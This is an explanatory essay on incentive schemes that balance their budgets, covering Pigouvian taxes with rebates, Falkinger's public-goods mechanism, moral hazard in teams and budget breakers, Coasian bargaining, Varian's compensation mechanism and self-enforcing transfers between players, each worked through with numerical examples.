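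| | Each contributes | Group total | Payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted without the scheme | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| Predicted with a rate of 2/3 | 30 | 120 | 200 |
| Efficient outcome | 40 | 160 | 205 |

The rate of 2/3 leaves contributions a quarter below the efficient level, but each person should still gain 40 of the possible 45 points. Falkinger and colleagues report that the scheme immediately produced large efficiency gains in many different settings, and that the equilibrium predicted behaviour rather well once the scheme was in place. Bracht and colleagues later tried it on pairs of students, in an experiment that also tested payments between agents. The predicted total was 38 per pair. Contributions averaged 52 in the first five rounds and 39 in the last five, compared with 23 at the end of the rounds without the scheme.

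This good match is a little surprising, because people who simply react to the previous round would never settle on a stable contribution. In the four-person game, a person's best contribution is 90 minus twice the average contribution of the other three. If everyone expects an average of 35, everyone gives 20. If everyone then expects 20 in the next round, everyone gives 50.

Chen (2002) reports that in every experiment on such mechanisms that converged to the predicted equilibrium, the game was supermodular, which roughly means that each person wants to do more when the others do more. Chen (2005), in *Dynamic Stability of Nash-Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms*, shows that whether Falkinger's scheme is supermodular depends on the subsidy rate. With these payoffs the rate would have to be at least 1, above the 2/3 used in the experiment.

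People may have settled down because they have longer memories than the simplest model assumes. Healy, whose dissertation includes tests of five public-goods mechanisms, found that people's behaviour was close to a best response to the average of recent rounds. If people in the four-person game respond to the average of at least the last three rounds, their contributions do converge to 30.

### Who loses, and who would leave

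The four farms all gain from the balanced tax only because they are identical. Suppose one of them is larger and earns 16x − x²/2 from its crops, while the other three are unchanged. The harm per unit is the same, so the right tax is still 3, and every farm still cuts its pumping by 3 units.

| | Large farm | Each small farm |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping before and after | 15, then 12 | 9, then 6 |
| Tax paid | 36 | 18 |
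| Rebate received | 18 | 24 |
| Payoff with no scheme | 85.5 | 7.5 |
| Payoff with balanced tax | 72 | 18 |
| Payoff with tax and fixed side payments | 90 | 12 |

The group gains 18, but the large farm loses 13.5 because it pays tax on 12 units and receives a rebate based on its neighbours' 6. The designer can fix this by having each small farm pay the large one 6. These payments also sum to zero, and they don't change anyone's incentives because they don't depend on current pumping. Every farm is then 4.5 better off than with no scheme.

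In this case the tax, the rebate and the side payment cancel out exactly for every farm. The designer has in effect given each farm a free allowance equal to what it ought to pump, and charges or rewards it only for pumping more or less than that. The danger is that if the allowances depend on past pumping, farms that expect the scheme will pump more beforehand to get bigger allowances.

Fixed payments of this kind protect every agent against losing from the scheme as a whole, but they cannot always stop one agent from leaving while the others stay. In the original group of four identical farms, a farm that left would go back to pumping 9 units while the others stayed at 6, and it would end up with 22.5 instead of 18.

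Falkinger's scheme has the same problem. If one person leaves the four-person game, the rate of 2/3 equals the critical rate for the remaining three, who still contribute a total of 90 points. The person who left contributes 10 points, keeps 40 and earns 220 instead of 200. Bracht and colleagues call the scheme a "coercion" solution for this sort of reason, since nobody can escape it once it is in place.

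### Balancing exactly while leaving nobody worse off

Yan and colleagues build side payments into schemes for agents who adjust their behaviour gradually. Each agent moves its action in whichever direction raises its own payoff, without knowing the others' payoffs or where the equilibrium is. The regulator's payments have three parts. A part that is linear in the actions moves the equilibrium to the regulator's target, a quadratic part helps the agents settle there, and a side payment compensates anyone who would otherwise lose. Each part sums to zero across the agents, so the payments balance at every moment while the agents adjust.

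The paper's first example has two agents with these payoffs:

v₁ = 2x₁x₂ − (x₁ − 4)² − x₂²

v₂ = −(x₂ − 4)² − 2x₁x₂

Without a scheme they settle at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0, with payoffs of 0 and −16. Their total is highest at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 2, where agent 1 gets 12 and agent 2 gets −20. The total has risen by 8, but agent 2 has lost 4. One scheme that fixes this makes agent 1 pay agent 2 the amount

8 + 4(x₁ − 4) + 4(x₂ − 2)

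At the margin, this charges agent 1 for the harm that x₁ does to agent 2, and rewards agent 2 for the benefit that x₂ brings to agent 1. The new equilibrium is the best point, where agent 1 pays 8 and the final payoffs are 4 and −12. Each agent is better off by 4.

The accounting limit on voluntary schemes still applies. With three or more agents, it is the only restriction on the regulator's target, even if the regulator wants something other than the highest total. The extra restriction for two agents comes from requiring the new equilibrium to be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other combination of actions would make one agent better off without making the other worse off.

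Suppose two agents are at an equilibrium where changing either action would change their total payoff. Agent 1 has already chosen the best x₁ for itself, so a tiny change in x₁ barely affects its own payoff. Since all the money stays between the two agents, almost all of the change in the total must go to agent 2. In the same way, almost all the effect of changing x₂ goes to agent 1. Both agents could therefore gain if each moved its action a little in the other's favour, so the equilibrium is not Pareto efficient. A Pareto-efficient equilibrium requires at least one of the two actions to be at the level that maximises the total, given the other action. With a third agent, the regulator can avoid this restriction by arranging the payments so that one bystander wants an action raised and another wants it lowered.

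The restriction matters when the regulator values one agent's payoff more than the other's. If it counts agent 1's payoff twice as heavily as agent 2's, its preferred point is x₁ = 5.6 and x₂ = 3.2. The total there is above the baseline, but the two-agent restriction rules that point out, and the best point still available is x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 2.

Favouring an agent can also backfire. In the same example, once the regulator weights agent 2's payoff more than about 2.4 times as heavily as agent 1's, the total falls back to the baseline and neither agent ends up better off. Yan and colleagues call this the agent priority paradox. It arises because the weights apply to payoffs before any money changes hands. A regulator that wants to help agent 2 would do better to maximise the total and give agent 2 a larger share of the gain. Agent 2 could then end up with −8 instead of −16, and agent 1 would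 be no worse off.

For three or more agents, Yan and colleagues prove that suitable payments lead to the target from any starting point, even if the regulator does not know how quickly each agent adjusts. However, agents are guaranteed not to lose only once they have settled, so an agent could be worse off before then. The regulator also has to know everyone's payoffs to calculate the payments. Garjani and colleagues avoid the need for this information in problems of sharing limited resources by having agents propose prices as well as request quantities, but their payments balance only at the equilibrium.

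### Unknown harms, newcomers and unequal wealth

The original farm scheme's transfers sum to zero even if the designer sets the wrong tax rate, so a balanced budget doesn't show that the rate is right. If the designer charges r per unit instead of 3, each farm ends up (3 − r)²/2 below the best outcome. Small errors do little damage, since each farm loses only 0.5 at a rate of 2. At a rate of 6 each farm loses 4.5, which is as bad as no tax, and higher rates are worse.

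Another problem arises if new farms can join the scheme. If somebody registers a fifth farm that pumps nothing, it collects a rebate of 18, and each real farm's rebate falls from 18 to 13.5. Limiting rebates to a fixed list of farms would prevent this. A genuine newcomer would then pay the tax but receive no rebate, leaving a surplus, so the scheme would remain weakly balanced.

Falkinger's rate depends on the number of people, so a rate that is nearly ideal for one group can be too high for a smaller one. At a rate of 0.74, each person pays 0.26 of the cost of their own contribution. That is about right for four people, but three people would contribute too much. In large groups the rate is so close to 1 that checking contributions becomes essential. With a thousand people, someone who got away with falsely reporting a $100 contribution would gain nearly $99.90.

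Unequal incomes are a more serious problem for Falkinger's scheme than the simple formula suggests. In the four-person game with a rate of 2/3, someone with one more point of income than another contributes nine more points, as long as both contribute something. This multiple grows without limit as the rate approaches 3/4. Small differences in income therefore lead people to contribute either nothing or everything, and the formula no longer holds in those cases.

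For example, suppose one person has 44 points and the other three have 52 each. The poorest person contributes nothing and pays a penalty of about 27, which the richer three share as a reward for contributing about 41 each. Everyone still does better than without the scheme because the public good is so much larger, but the poorest person gains only about 33 points, while the others gain about 43 each.

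Other rules may work better when incomes are unequal. In *On a Mechanism that Improves Efficiency and Reduces Inequality*, Falvey, Lane and Luckraz (2022) studied groups whose members started with different amounts. When they replaced an equal division of the group's returns with another rule, average contributions rose significantly and income inequality fell.

A group that chooses its own rules may not pick the most efficient ones. In Putterman's experiment, people with unequal incomes voted on incentives to contribute, and they voted mainly in their own interest, with some concern for equality and fairness. The large farm would presumably vote against the balanced tax unless it came with the side payments.

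## Why do balanced rewards fail when only the group's result is visible?

The balanced tax on the four farms works because the designer can see how much each farm pumps, but in many groups only the combined result is visible. A law firm knows what it earned from a case, but it may not know how hard each partner worked on it. A partner who slacks saves all the effort and loses only a share of the income that effort would have brought in. Economists call this hidden slacking moral hazard.

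In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) proved that no rule for sharing out exactly what a team produces can make efficient effort an equilibrium. He concluded that incentive schemes that do not balance the budget need someone to run them, so firms with outside owners have an advantage over partnerships.

### Two workers

Two workers produce output worth a₁ + a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are their efforts, and an effort of a costs the worker a²/2. Legros (1989) uses the same example in his dissertation. Each further unit of effort produces 1 and costs a, so each worker's efficient effort is 1. Output is then 2 and the two workers' effort costs 1, so their total welfare is 1.

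If the workers split the output equally, each receives only half of what an extra unit of effort produces, so each stops at 1/2 a unit of effort. Output is then 1, each worker's effort costs 1/8, and total welfare is 3/4.

Larger teams do much worse. Ten workers with equal shares each supply an effort of 1/10 and achieve a total welfare of 0.95, out of a possible 5. In 1988 the chemical company Du Pont announced a group bonus plan for its fibres division. *階層組織の失敗* (鵜野, 2024), a Japanese review of research on team incentives, gives the example of a marketing specialist there who cuts $10,000 from her advertising budget. If half the saving went into a bonus pool for 20,000 employees, she would receive 25 cents.

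### Why no balanced rule works

Let x be the team's output and s_i(x) the pay of worker i. If we treat the output as money that the workers pay in, the designer's surplus is x − Σ s_i(x). Strong balance at every level of output means that

Σ s_i(x) = x

There is a quick argument that no such rule can work. At the efficient effort, the last unit of effort costs as much as it produces:

∂x/∂a_i = v_i′(a_i)

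Here v_i is worker i's cost of effort. But a worker chooses effort by comparing its cost with the extra pay:

s_i′(x) · ∂x/∂a_i = v_i′(a_i)

Both conditions can hold only if s_i′(x) = 1 for every worker, meaning that each worker receives all of any extra output. But pay always adds up to output, so the slopes s_i′(x) must add up to 1, and they cannot all equal 1 when there are two or more workers.

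Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, calls this argument a "fake proof" because it covers only rules smooth enough to have a slope. It doesn't cover a bonus for reaching a target, because pay jumps at the target. A balanced rule with a jump can also fail. Suppose worker 1 must pay worker 2 a fine whenever output falls below 2. The fine would deter worker 1 from slacking, but worker 2 could collect it by slacking a little.

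The general proof builds on this difficulty. Suppose output is a small amount ε below its efficient level x*. Any worker j could have caused this alone, by cutting effort from the efficient level a_j* to some lower level a_j(ε). To deter worker j, the loss of pay must be at least as large as the saving in effort:

s_j(x*) − s_j(x* − ε) ≥ v_j(a_j*) − v_j(a_j(ε))

Nobody knows who slacked, so this must hold for every worker at the same output. When we add it up over the workers, balance makes the left side equal to ε:

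ε ≥ Σ_j [v_j(a_j*) − v_j(a_j(ε))]

Each saving on the right is close to ε, because the last unit of efficient effort costs as much as it produces. With n workers, the right side is therefore close to nε, and the inequality fails.

In the example, a worker who causes a shortfall of 0.1 saves 0.095 in effort. Deterring both workers means cutting their combined pay by at least 0.19. But the team has lost only 0.1 of output, and a balanced scheme must pay out everything the team produces, so it can't withhold the other 0.09.

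The proof relies on workers being able to reduce their effort slightly. If each worker could only supply an effort of 1 or do nothing, slacking would reduce the team's output by 1 and save the slacker 1/2. Equal shares would then be just enough to support the optimum.

### A bonus that the whole team can lose

Weak balance removes the obstacle, because it allows the designer to keep money:

Σ s_i(x) ≤ x

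Border gives a simple, general rule. The designer sets each worker's bonus above the cost of that worker's efficient effort, keeps the total of the bonuses below the efficient output, and pays them only if output reaches that level.

The designer can pay the two workers 0.9 each if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. If one worker exerts an effort of 1, the other gains 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 by doing the same. Any lower effort forfeits the bonus, so the best alternative is to do nothing and get 0. Any higher effort costs more and brings no extra pay. The optimum is therefore an equilibrium, and the designer keeps 0.2.

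With bonuses of 1 each, the workers receive everything they produce and the designer keeps nothing, so the scheme is strongly balanced on path. Holmstrom's theorem rules out only schemes that balance at every output, including outputs that never occur in equilibrium. The designer therefore has to be able to take money only from a team that falls short.

However, a group bonus has other equilibria. If one worker does nothing, the other would have to supply an effort of 2 to reach the target, at a cost of 2, to earn a bonus of 0.9 or 1. The other worker does better by also doing nothing, so zero effort by both is an equilibrium. The workers may also reach the target by dividing the effort unfairly. With bonuses of 0.9, efforts of 1.3 and 0.7 are an equilibrium, because the harder worker's cost of 0.845 is less than the bonus.

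A different scheme avoids these bad equilibria. According to Legros, Holmstrom also suggested that each partner post a bond and then receive the team's entire output. In the example, the designer can charge each worker 1 and pay each of them x. Each worker then earns a full unit for every unit of effort, so each supplies an effort of 1 whatever the other does. But a worker must be able to pay 1 if the team produces nothing, and the designer would lose money if output ever exceeded 2.

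| Scheme | Equilibrium effort, each | Total welfare | Designer keeps at that effort | Designer keeps if output is 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus of 0.9 each | 1 (or 0) | 1 (or 0) | 0.2 (or 0) | 1.9 |
| Bonus of 1 each | 1 (or 0) | 1 (or 0) | 0 | 1.9 |
| Full output to each, less 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

### Who keeps the forfeited money?

A team cannot easily impose a group penalty on itself. Suppose output is 1.9. The contract gives the workers nothing, so both would rather cancel it and take 0.95 each. If they expect to do this, the penalty deters nobody and they are back to equal shares. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that the team therefore needs an outsider, often called a budget breaker, who has a right to the forfeited output and will refuse to renegotiate. Holmstrom's manager has this role and need not supervise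 anyone.

But a budget breaker gains when the team fails. Eswaran and Kotwal argue in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (1984) that this may destroy the equilibrium. With bonuses of 0.9, the budget breaker gets 0.2 if the team succeeds. Suppose she secretly offers worker 1 a payment of 0.95 to supply an effort of only 0.9. Output falls to 1.9, both workers forfeit their bonuses, and she keeps 0.95 after paying the bribe. Worker 1 ends up with about 0.55 instead of 0.4. Worker 2 is paid nothing for his effort and loses 0.5.

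Under the bond scheme, the outsider gains very little from a small shortfall but can still profit by bribing a worker to cause a large one. If worker 1 does nothing, output is 1 and the outsider keeps 1. Worker 1 loses 1 in pay but saves 1/2 in effort, so any bribe between 1/2 and 1 leaves both worker 1 and the outsider better off, again at worker 2's expense.

Eswaran and Kotwal offer this as a reason firms spend so much on supervision when a group penalty would be cheaper. Martin Gaynor replied in 1989 that workers who can see the output will know something is wrong and can dismiss the outsider. He added that outsiders would have to compete for the job, and that one on a fixed fee would have no reason to bribe anyone.

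鵜野 sets out the case Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller made in 1992 in defence of the original argument. They argued that employees usually cannot dismiss their boss, that output may fall through bad luck, and that workers may be unable to check the accounts. A union representative at Du Pont, for example, asked how employees would know whether they had reached the profit target. A fixed fee also does not settle who receives the forfeited output, and even a charity would have a reason to bribe a worker if it would receive the money.

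I think Hammond and Miller's last point is the hardest to answer. Only someone who wants the forfeited money would stop the team from renegotiating, but that person gains if the team fails. Wanting to keep a good reputation may restrain an outsider who expects to run many such schemes, though Hammond and Miller argue that this restraint fails if everyone knows when the last scheme will be.

One solution is for an outsider who gains from the team's success to fund the reward. *Slack and Budget Breaking in Threshold Team Production* (2026) considers a task that someone outside the team wants finished on time, with that person funding a fixed bounty for finishing it. The paper tests whether the bounty still works when groups of workers agree to delay and compensate one another. If timely completion is worth more to the funder than the bounty, the funder has no reason to sabotage it. The team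 receives more money than it pays in, so the scheme is weakly balanced only if the funder counts as a participant, like the fishing village that pays to protect its lake.

### Punishing workers at random

Holmstrom's theorem assumes that workers care only about their average pay. Rasmusen shows that if they dislike risk, a balanced contract can support efficient effort without an outsider. When output falls short, a "scapegoat" contract takes money from one randomly chosen worker and divides it among the others, while a "massacre" contract punishes everyone except one randomly chosen worker, who takes everything. With two workers, the contracts are the same.

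Suppose each unit of pay up to 1 is worth 1 to a worker, but each further unit is worth only 1/2. If output reaches 2, each of the two workers receives 1. If it falls short, a coin toss picks one worker to receive no pay and give 1/4 from savings to the other, who also takes all the output. A worker who slacks does best to cut effort to 1/4, which reduces output to 1.25. The slacker then has an even chance of losing 0.25 or receiving 1.5, which is worth only 1.25. This gamble is worth 0.5 on average. After the cost of effort, slacking is worth about 0.47, compared with 0.5 for working properly. A worker who didn't mind risk would value the coin toss the same as equal shares, and would gain by slacking.

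Rasmusen proves that such contracts work if the workers dislike risk enough or have enough to lose. For identical workers, the massacre contract works whenever any other balanced contract does, because it creates the greatest possible risk.

The workers might still renegotiate, since everyone would prefer to cancel the draw and share the output until the draw produces winners, who will object. Rasmusen therefore suggests holding the draw after the workers have chosen their efforts but before anyone sees the output. His model leaves out bad luck, which is a serious omission because a run of it would ruin people who had worked hard. As with a group bonus, there may also be other, inefficient equilibria.

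### When the output shows who is innocent

A balanced scheme can also succeed if the output shows that a particular worker did not slack. Suppose two workers can each either work, at a cost of 0.5, or do nothing. They produce 2 if both work, 1.4 if only worker 1 works, 1.2 if only worker 2 works and 0.6 if neither does. Under equal shares, worker 2 would rather do nothing and receive 0.7 than work and have 0.5 left after the cost of working. But an output of 1.4 shows that worker 1 worked, so the contract can give worker 1 all of it. Likewise, it can give worker 2 all of an output of 1.2. Each worker then does better by working, and all the money stays in the team.

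Legros shows that this principle holds generally when there are finitely many actions. If, for every shortfall one worker could cause alone, there is another worker who could not have caused it alone, that innocent worker can collect the fines and act as the budget breaker. Legros and Matthews (1993), in *Efficient and nearly efficient partnerships*, find that almost all partnerships with finitely many actions can support full efficiency. Some partnerships in which the workers' efforts are useless without each other can too. If output is twice the smaller of two workers' efforts, a worker who cuts effort by one unit from the optimum reduces each worker's half of the output by one unit, so equal shares support the optimum.

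Smooth partnerships like the original example can come very close. In Legros and Matthews's solution, one partner occasionally chooses the wrong effort on purpose. Suppose worker 1 supplies an effort of 1 on 99% of days and none on the rest, without telling worker 2, who always supplies 1. Output is then either 2 or 1, and can fall below 1 only if worker 2 slacks.

A contract can use this fact by paying worker 1 (x − 1)²/2 and worker 2 the rest when output x is at least 1. Worker 1's payment exactly covers the cost of whatever effort worker 1 supplied, so worker 1 is willing to idle at random. If output is below 1, worker 1 takes all of it and worker 2 also pays worker 1 a fine of 25. Worker 2 could gain about 0.24 by working half as hard if there were no fine, but with the fine, any slacking brings a 1% chance of losing 25, an average loss of 0.25.

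Total welfare averages 0.995, all the money stays with the workers, and nobody pays the fine in equilibrium. A fixed side payment can divide the gain more evenly. If worker 1 is idle on only one day in a thousand, welfare rises to 0.9995, but the fine must be about 250. Legros and Matthews conclude that the only limit on efficiency is how much the partners can afford to lose.

Legros takes this as evidence that partnerships do not need a budget breaker or a supervisor. I find it less reassuring in practice, because worker 1 has no reason to be idle at exactly the right rate, and few workers could pay a fine more than ten times the value of a day's output.

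### Noisy output and unknown options

Randomness in output can help identify who slacked. *Linear Inequality Methods to Enforce Partnerships under Uncertainty* (d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, 1998) reviews conditions under which a balanced scheme can use this information. More measures of output also help. *Joint Production in Teams* finds that when each of n workers chooses a single level of effort, an efficient balanced scheme that never fines anyone generally exists only if there are more than n/(n − 1) separate measures. For example, two workers need at least three measures, while three workers need at least two.

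Even repeating the game may not help if there are too few possible outcomes. In *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986) give an example in which the partners remain a fixed distance from efficiency if they discount the future at all, however little.

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove that if the budget has to balance only on average, a scheme can support any efficient combination of actions, as long as the team as a whole does at least as well as it would outside. In the bond scheme, for example, if luck raises or lowers output but averages out to zero, the designer keeps 2 − x, which is also zero on average. An outsider must still cover the loss whenever output is above 2.

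A group bonus is much more sensitive to luck. Suppose efficient effort produces 2 on average, but output is 1.98 on 99 days out of 100 and 3.98 on the other. The workers earn their bonus on only one day in a hundred. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) studies workers who know the average output but not how it varies, and who judge a contract by the worst case. Suppose also that the team produces nothing unless every member works, and that payments cannot be negative. Then zero effort is the only equilibrium that remains under this uncertainty, unless every worker's pay is a fixed amount plus a fixed fraction of output.

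The designer may also not know about some of the workers' options. In *Robust Incentives for Teams*, Dai and Toikka (2017) describe a contest in which the worker who produces more wins a bonus. Each worker may have a way to get ahead at the other's expense, such as claiming credit for the other's work. If both do this, they may produce nothing, and the designer still has to pay the bonus.

Dai and Toikka look for the contract that guarantees the highest total payoff, whatever other options the workers turn out to have. Among balanced contracts that never fine anyone, the best one pays each worker a fixed share of the output. Everyone's pay then rises and falls together, so no one can gain by shifting output away from a colleague. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a 2026 survey, gives a similar reason for paying a single worker a fixed fraction of output: any unforeseen action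 that benefits the worker also benefits the employer.

Workers still free-ride under fixed shares. In the two-worker example, this loses a quarter of the possible welfare. Dai and Toikka also find that the guarantee has value only if the team is profitable enough to begin with.

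## Can agents pay one another instead of being paid by a designer?

When one agent pays another, the recipient gains exactly what the payer gives up. Transfers between agents therefore sum to zero whatever anyone does, and no outsider has to hold the money. But self-interested agents may not offer the payments that lead to a good outcome. They also need to see the actions they are paying for, so these schemes do not help a team whose members can hide their slacking.

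### Bargaining over an externality

In 1960 Ronald Coase discussed a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land and do more damage than the grazing is worth. If the law allows the cattle to stray, the farmer can pay the rancher to keep them away. If the law forbids it, the rancher would have to buy the farmer's permission, which would cost more than the grazing is worth. The cattle stay off the crops in both cases. According to the Coase theorem, agents bargain their way to an efficient outcome whoever holds the legal right. Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, list its conditions as well-defined property rights, no transaction costs and fully symmetric information.

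The two farms on the river could reach their deal this way without a designer. If the upstream farm has the right to pollute, the downstream farm can pay it between 30 and 50 to stop, as before. If the downstream farm has the right to clean water, the upstream farm will offer at most 30 for permission to pollute, and the downstream farm, which would lose 50, will refuse. The water is clean either way, but the upstream farm is at least 30 better off when it has the right to pollute.

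The bargain can easily fail when the conditions do not hold. If lawyers cost more than 20, the deal is not worth making. If the upstream farm doesn't know that the downstream farm's loss is 40, it may hold out for 45 and get nothing. And if the harm falls on fifty farms that lose 1 each, each would like the others to pay.

### Letting each farm name the other's price

Coase did not specify how the bargaining should proceed. *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed* (Varian, 1994) proposed a two-stage procedure called the compensation mechanism. It is meant for settings where the agents know one another's payoffs but the regulator does not.

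Suppose the upstream farm earns 12x − x²/2 from x units of fertiliser, and the runoff costs the downstream farm x²/2. If the upstream farm doesn't pay for the runoff, it uses 12 units. The efficient amount is 6 units, where the upstream farm's marginal earnings, 12 − x, equal the marginal harm, x. The Pigouvian tax is therefore 6 per unit.

In the first stage, both farms name a price per unit at the same time. The downstream farm's price, p_D, is the tax that the upstream farm will pay. The upstream farm's price, p_U, is the compensation that the downstream farm will receive. In the second stage, the upstream farm chooses x. It also pays a penalty if the two prices differ, so the payoffs are

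Upstream: 12x − x²/2 − p_D x − (p_U − p_D)²

Downstream: p_U x − x²/2

We can solve this by working backwards. Facing a tax of p_D, the upstream farm uses 12 − p_D units of fertiliser. Its own price, p_U, affects only its penalty, so it wants p_U to equal p_D. The downstream farm neither pays nor receives p_D, but can use it to influence how much fertiliser the upstream farm uses. It wants fertiliser use to rise until the harm from another unit equals the compensation for that unit, which happens at x = p_U. It therefore chooses p_D so that 12 − p_D = p_U. Both conditions hold only when both prices are 6.

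No other price works. If both prices were 8, the downstream farm would want 8 units of runoff, so it would cut the tax to 4 to get more. If both prices were 4, it would want only 4 units and would raise the tax to 8. It would leave the tax unchanged only when its compensation equals the marginal harm.

In this version the upstream farm pays 36 in total and ends up much worse off than with no scheme, so it would not join voluntarily. The regulator can reverse the payments by making the downstream farm pay for every unit below 12. Both farms then gain, and their marginal incentives stay the same.

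| | Fertiliser | Upstream payoff | Downstream payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 12 | 72 | −72 | 0 |
| Upstream pays 6 for each unit used | 6 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Downstream pays 6 for each unit below 12 | 6 | 90 | −54 | 36 |

Varian (1995) shows in *Coase, Competition, and Compensation* that the Pigouvian solution to a simple externality and one particular Coasian solution are both competitive equilibria, but start from different endowments.

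In equilibrium the regulator breaks even, because the two prices are equal and nobody pays a penalty. Out of equilibrium the scheme can lose money. If p_U is 8 and p_D is 4, the upstream farm uses 8 units, and the regulator collects 32 in tax and 16 in penalties but pays out 64, a loss of 16. The two farms could collude to cause this loss. A penalty of 12 times the difference between the prices would prevent such losses, as long as fertiliser use never exceeds 12 units. With a third farm, the regulator could instead pass any surplus or deficit to whichever farm had no influence on it, so the transfers would always sum to zero.

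The farms also need some foresight to find the equilibrium. If both start at 8 and each responds to the other's last price, the prices cycle forever. They settle at 6 if the downstream farm adjusts its price only part of the way each time.

### Paying the other player to cooperate

A simpler version, which needs no regulator to set up taxes, lets each agent offer to pay the other directly. James Andreoni and Hal Varian tested it in 1999 on a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Player 1 got 6 and player 2 got 7 if both cooperated, and they got 3 and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 9 as player 1 or 11 as player 2, and the cooperator got nothing. Before choosing, each player made a binding offer to pay the other for cooperating.

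If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gains 3 by defecting, so player 2 has to offer 3 to prevent this. Likewise, player 1 has to offer 4, because player 2 would gain 4 by defecting. A smaller offer would fail and a larger one would waste money. Each payment equals what the recipient would gain by defecting, which may be much less than the harm to the payer. For example, player 1 offers 4 but would lose 6 if player 2 defected. In the compensation mechanism, the price equals the marginal harm instead.

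### Promises that depend on what both players do

Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, allowed much more flexible promises. Before the game, each player can commit to payments that depend on the combination of everyone's actions, including the payer's own. Jackson and Wilkie found that even with this flexibility, players can fail to reach an efficient outcome when everyone is fully informed and contracts cost nothing.

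A prisoner's dilemma from *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows why. Each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Suppose player 1 promises to pay player 2 slightly more than 0.2 if player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. Player 1 will then defect, and player 2 does best to cooperate and collect the payment, which leaves player 1 with almost 0.8.

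Player 2 cannot prevent this by making promises too, because player 1 can also promise to hand back whatever player 2 pays for each combination of actions. Each player can therefore secure almost 0.8 against any promises the other is known to have made. But together they never get more than 1.2, so at least one of them always wants to change its promises, and cooperation cannot last.

With three or more players, this argument no longer works. A player can hand back the payments it receives, but it cannot undo the payments that the others make to one another. The others can use those payments to make any player who changes its promises worse off, so efficient outcomes are easier to support.

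### Self-enforcing transfers

Liu and colleagues restrict the promises instead. Each payment depends only on whether its recipient sticks to an agreed action. The agreement and the payments together form what they call a self-enforcing transfer equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

- No player can gain more by departing from the agreed action than it forfeits in payments.
- No player promises any group of others more than it could lose if that group departed from the agreement.

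In the dilemma, the two players agree to cooperate and promise to pay each other 0.4. The payments cancel out, so each gets 0.6. The table gives one player's payoffs, assuming both keep their promises.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no payments | 0.6 | 0 |
| Defect, no payments | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cooperate, payments of 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Defect, payments of 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

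Defecting no longer brings any gain. Each player is willing to promise 0.4 because it would lose 0.6 if the other defected.

Liu and colleagues prove that such payments can support the outcome with the highest total payoff in any polymatrix game, meaning a game in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate two-player interactions. Each player offers each neighbour the difference between its payoff under the agreement and the worst payoff that neighbour could leave it with. A neighbour who breaks the agreement forfeits this payment, which is at least as large as the payer's loss from the breach. Because the agreed outcome has the highest total payoff, the other players together lose at least as much as a deviator gains, so the forfeited payments cover that gain. In effect, the payments are a Pigouvian charge set by the players whom the deviation would harm.

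Because the interactions are separate, no player has to pay twice to avoid the same loss. Without that separation, if either of two neighbours could ruin a farm's crop worth 10, the farm might have to offer each of them up to 10, but it would never promise 20 to protect that crop.

### Where the guarantee falls short

A player in this game makes two decisions: what to promise, and later how to act. The self-enforcing equilibrium considers changes to only one of these decisions at a time, as if a different person made each one. (Game theorists call this the agent normal form.) A real player can withdraw its promise and change its action too, and Liu and colleagues give a game in which this rules out the efficient outcome:

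| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.55 |
| Player 1 defects | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Player 2 must promise at least 0.4 to stop player 1 from defecting. That leaves player 2 with 0.2, but it could guarantee itself at least 0.5 by promising nothing and defecting, so player 1 would have to pay back at least 0.3. Player 1 will never pay more than 0.2, because it could promise nothing, keep cooperating and lose at most 0.2 if player 2 defected. No payments satisfy both players, even though cooperation would raise their total from 1 to 1.2.

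A promise of 0.4 from player 2 alone nevertheless meets both conditions for a self-enforcing equilibrium. Player 2 is left with 0.2, less than half of what it gets with no scheme. A self-enforcing equilibrium therefore does not guarantee that every player would want to take part.

The original dilemma does pass the stricter test. If one player promises less than 0.4, the other can defect, and the first still does best to cooperate because the other has promised to pay for it. The first player then ends up with 0.4 instead of 0.6. Under Jackson and Wilkie's rules, the first player could have avoided this response by promising to return the payment.

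A mediator can solve the problem by offering each player a package that fixes both its payment and its action. Players can accept or refuse the package, but they cannot take the payment and choose a different action. In the game above, the mediator can bind both players to cooperate without any payments. Each player then gets 0.6, while refusing would guarantee only 0.5.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in any finite game, a mediator can support any outcome whose total payoff is at least that of the worst Nash equilibrium. The payments still sum to zero and follow the formula given earlier for sharing out a gain equally, except that b_i is now the lowest payoff the other players could force on player i. This is a weak form of the participation constraint. The others might hurt themselves by carrying out such a punishment, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the threat is not credible.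 A player who doubts it may prefer to refuse to take part. The mediator also needs the power to enforce actions, and anyone with that power could already stop the upstream farm from polluting.

### Payments between learning agents

Liu and colleagues also give a payment rule for software agents that learn by trial and error and know only their own payoffs. In every round, each agent pays each neighbour the difference between what it got from their interaction and the least the neighbour could have left it with. In the dilemma, an agent pays a cooperating partner 0.6 if it cooperated itself and 0.8 if it defected. When the payments an agent receives are added to its payoff, it gets 1.2 by cooperating with a cooperator and 1 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 0.8 by cooperating and 0.2 by defecting. Agents that learn from these totals will learn to cooperate.

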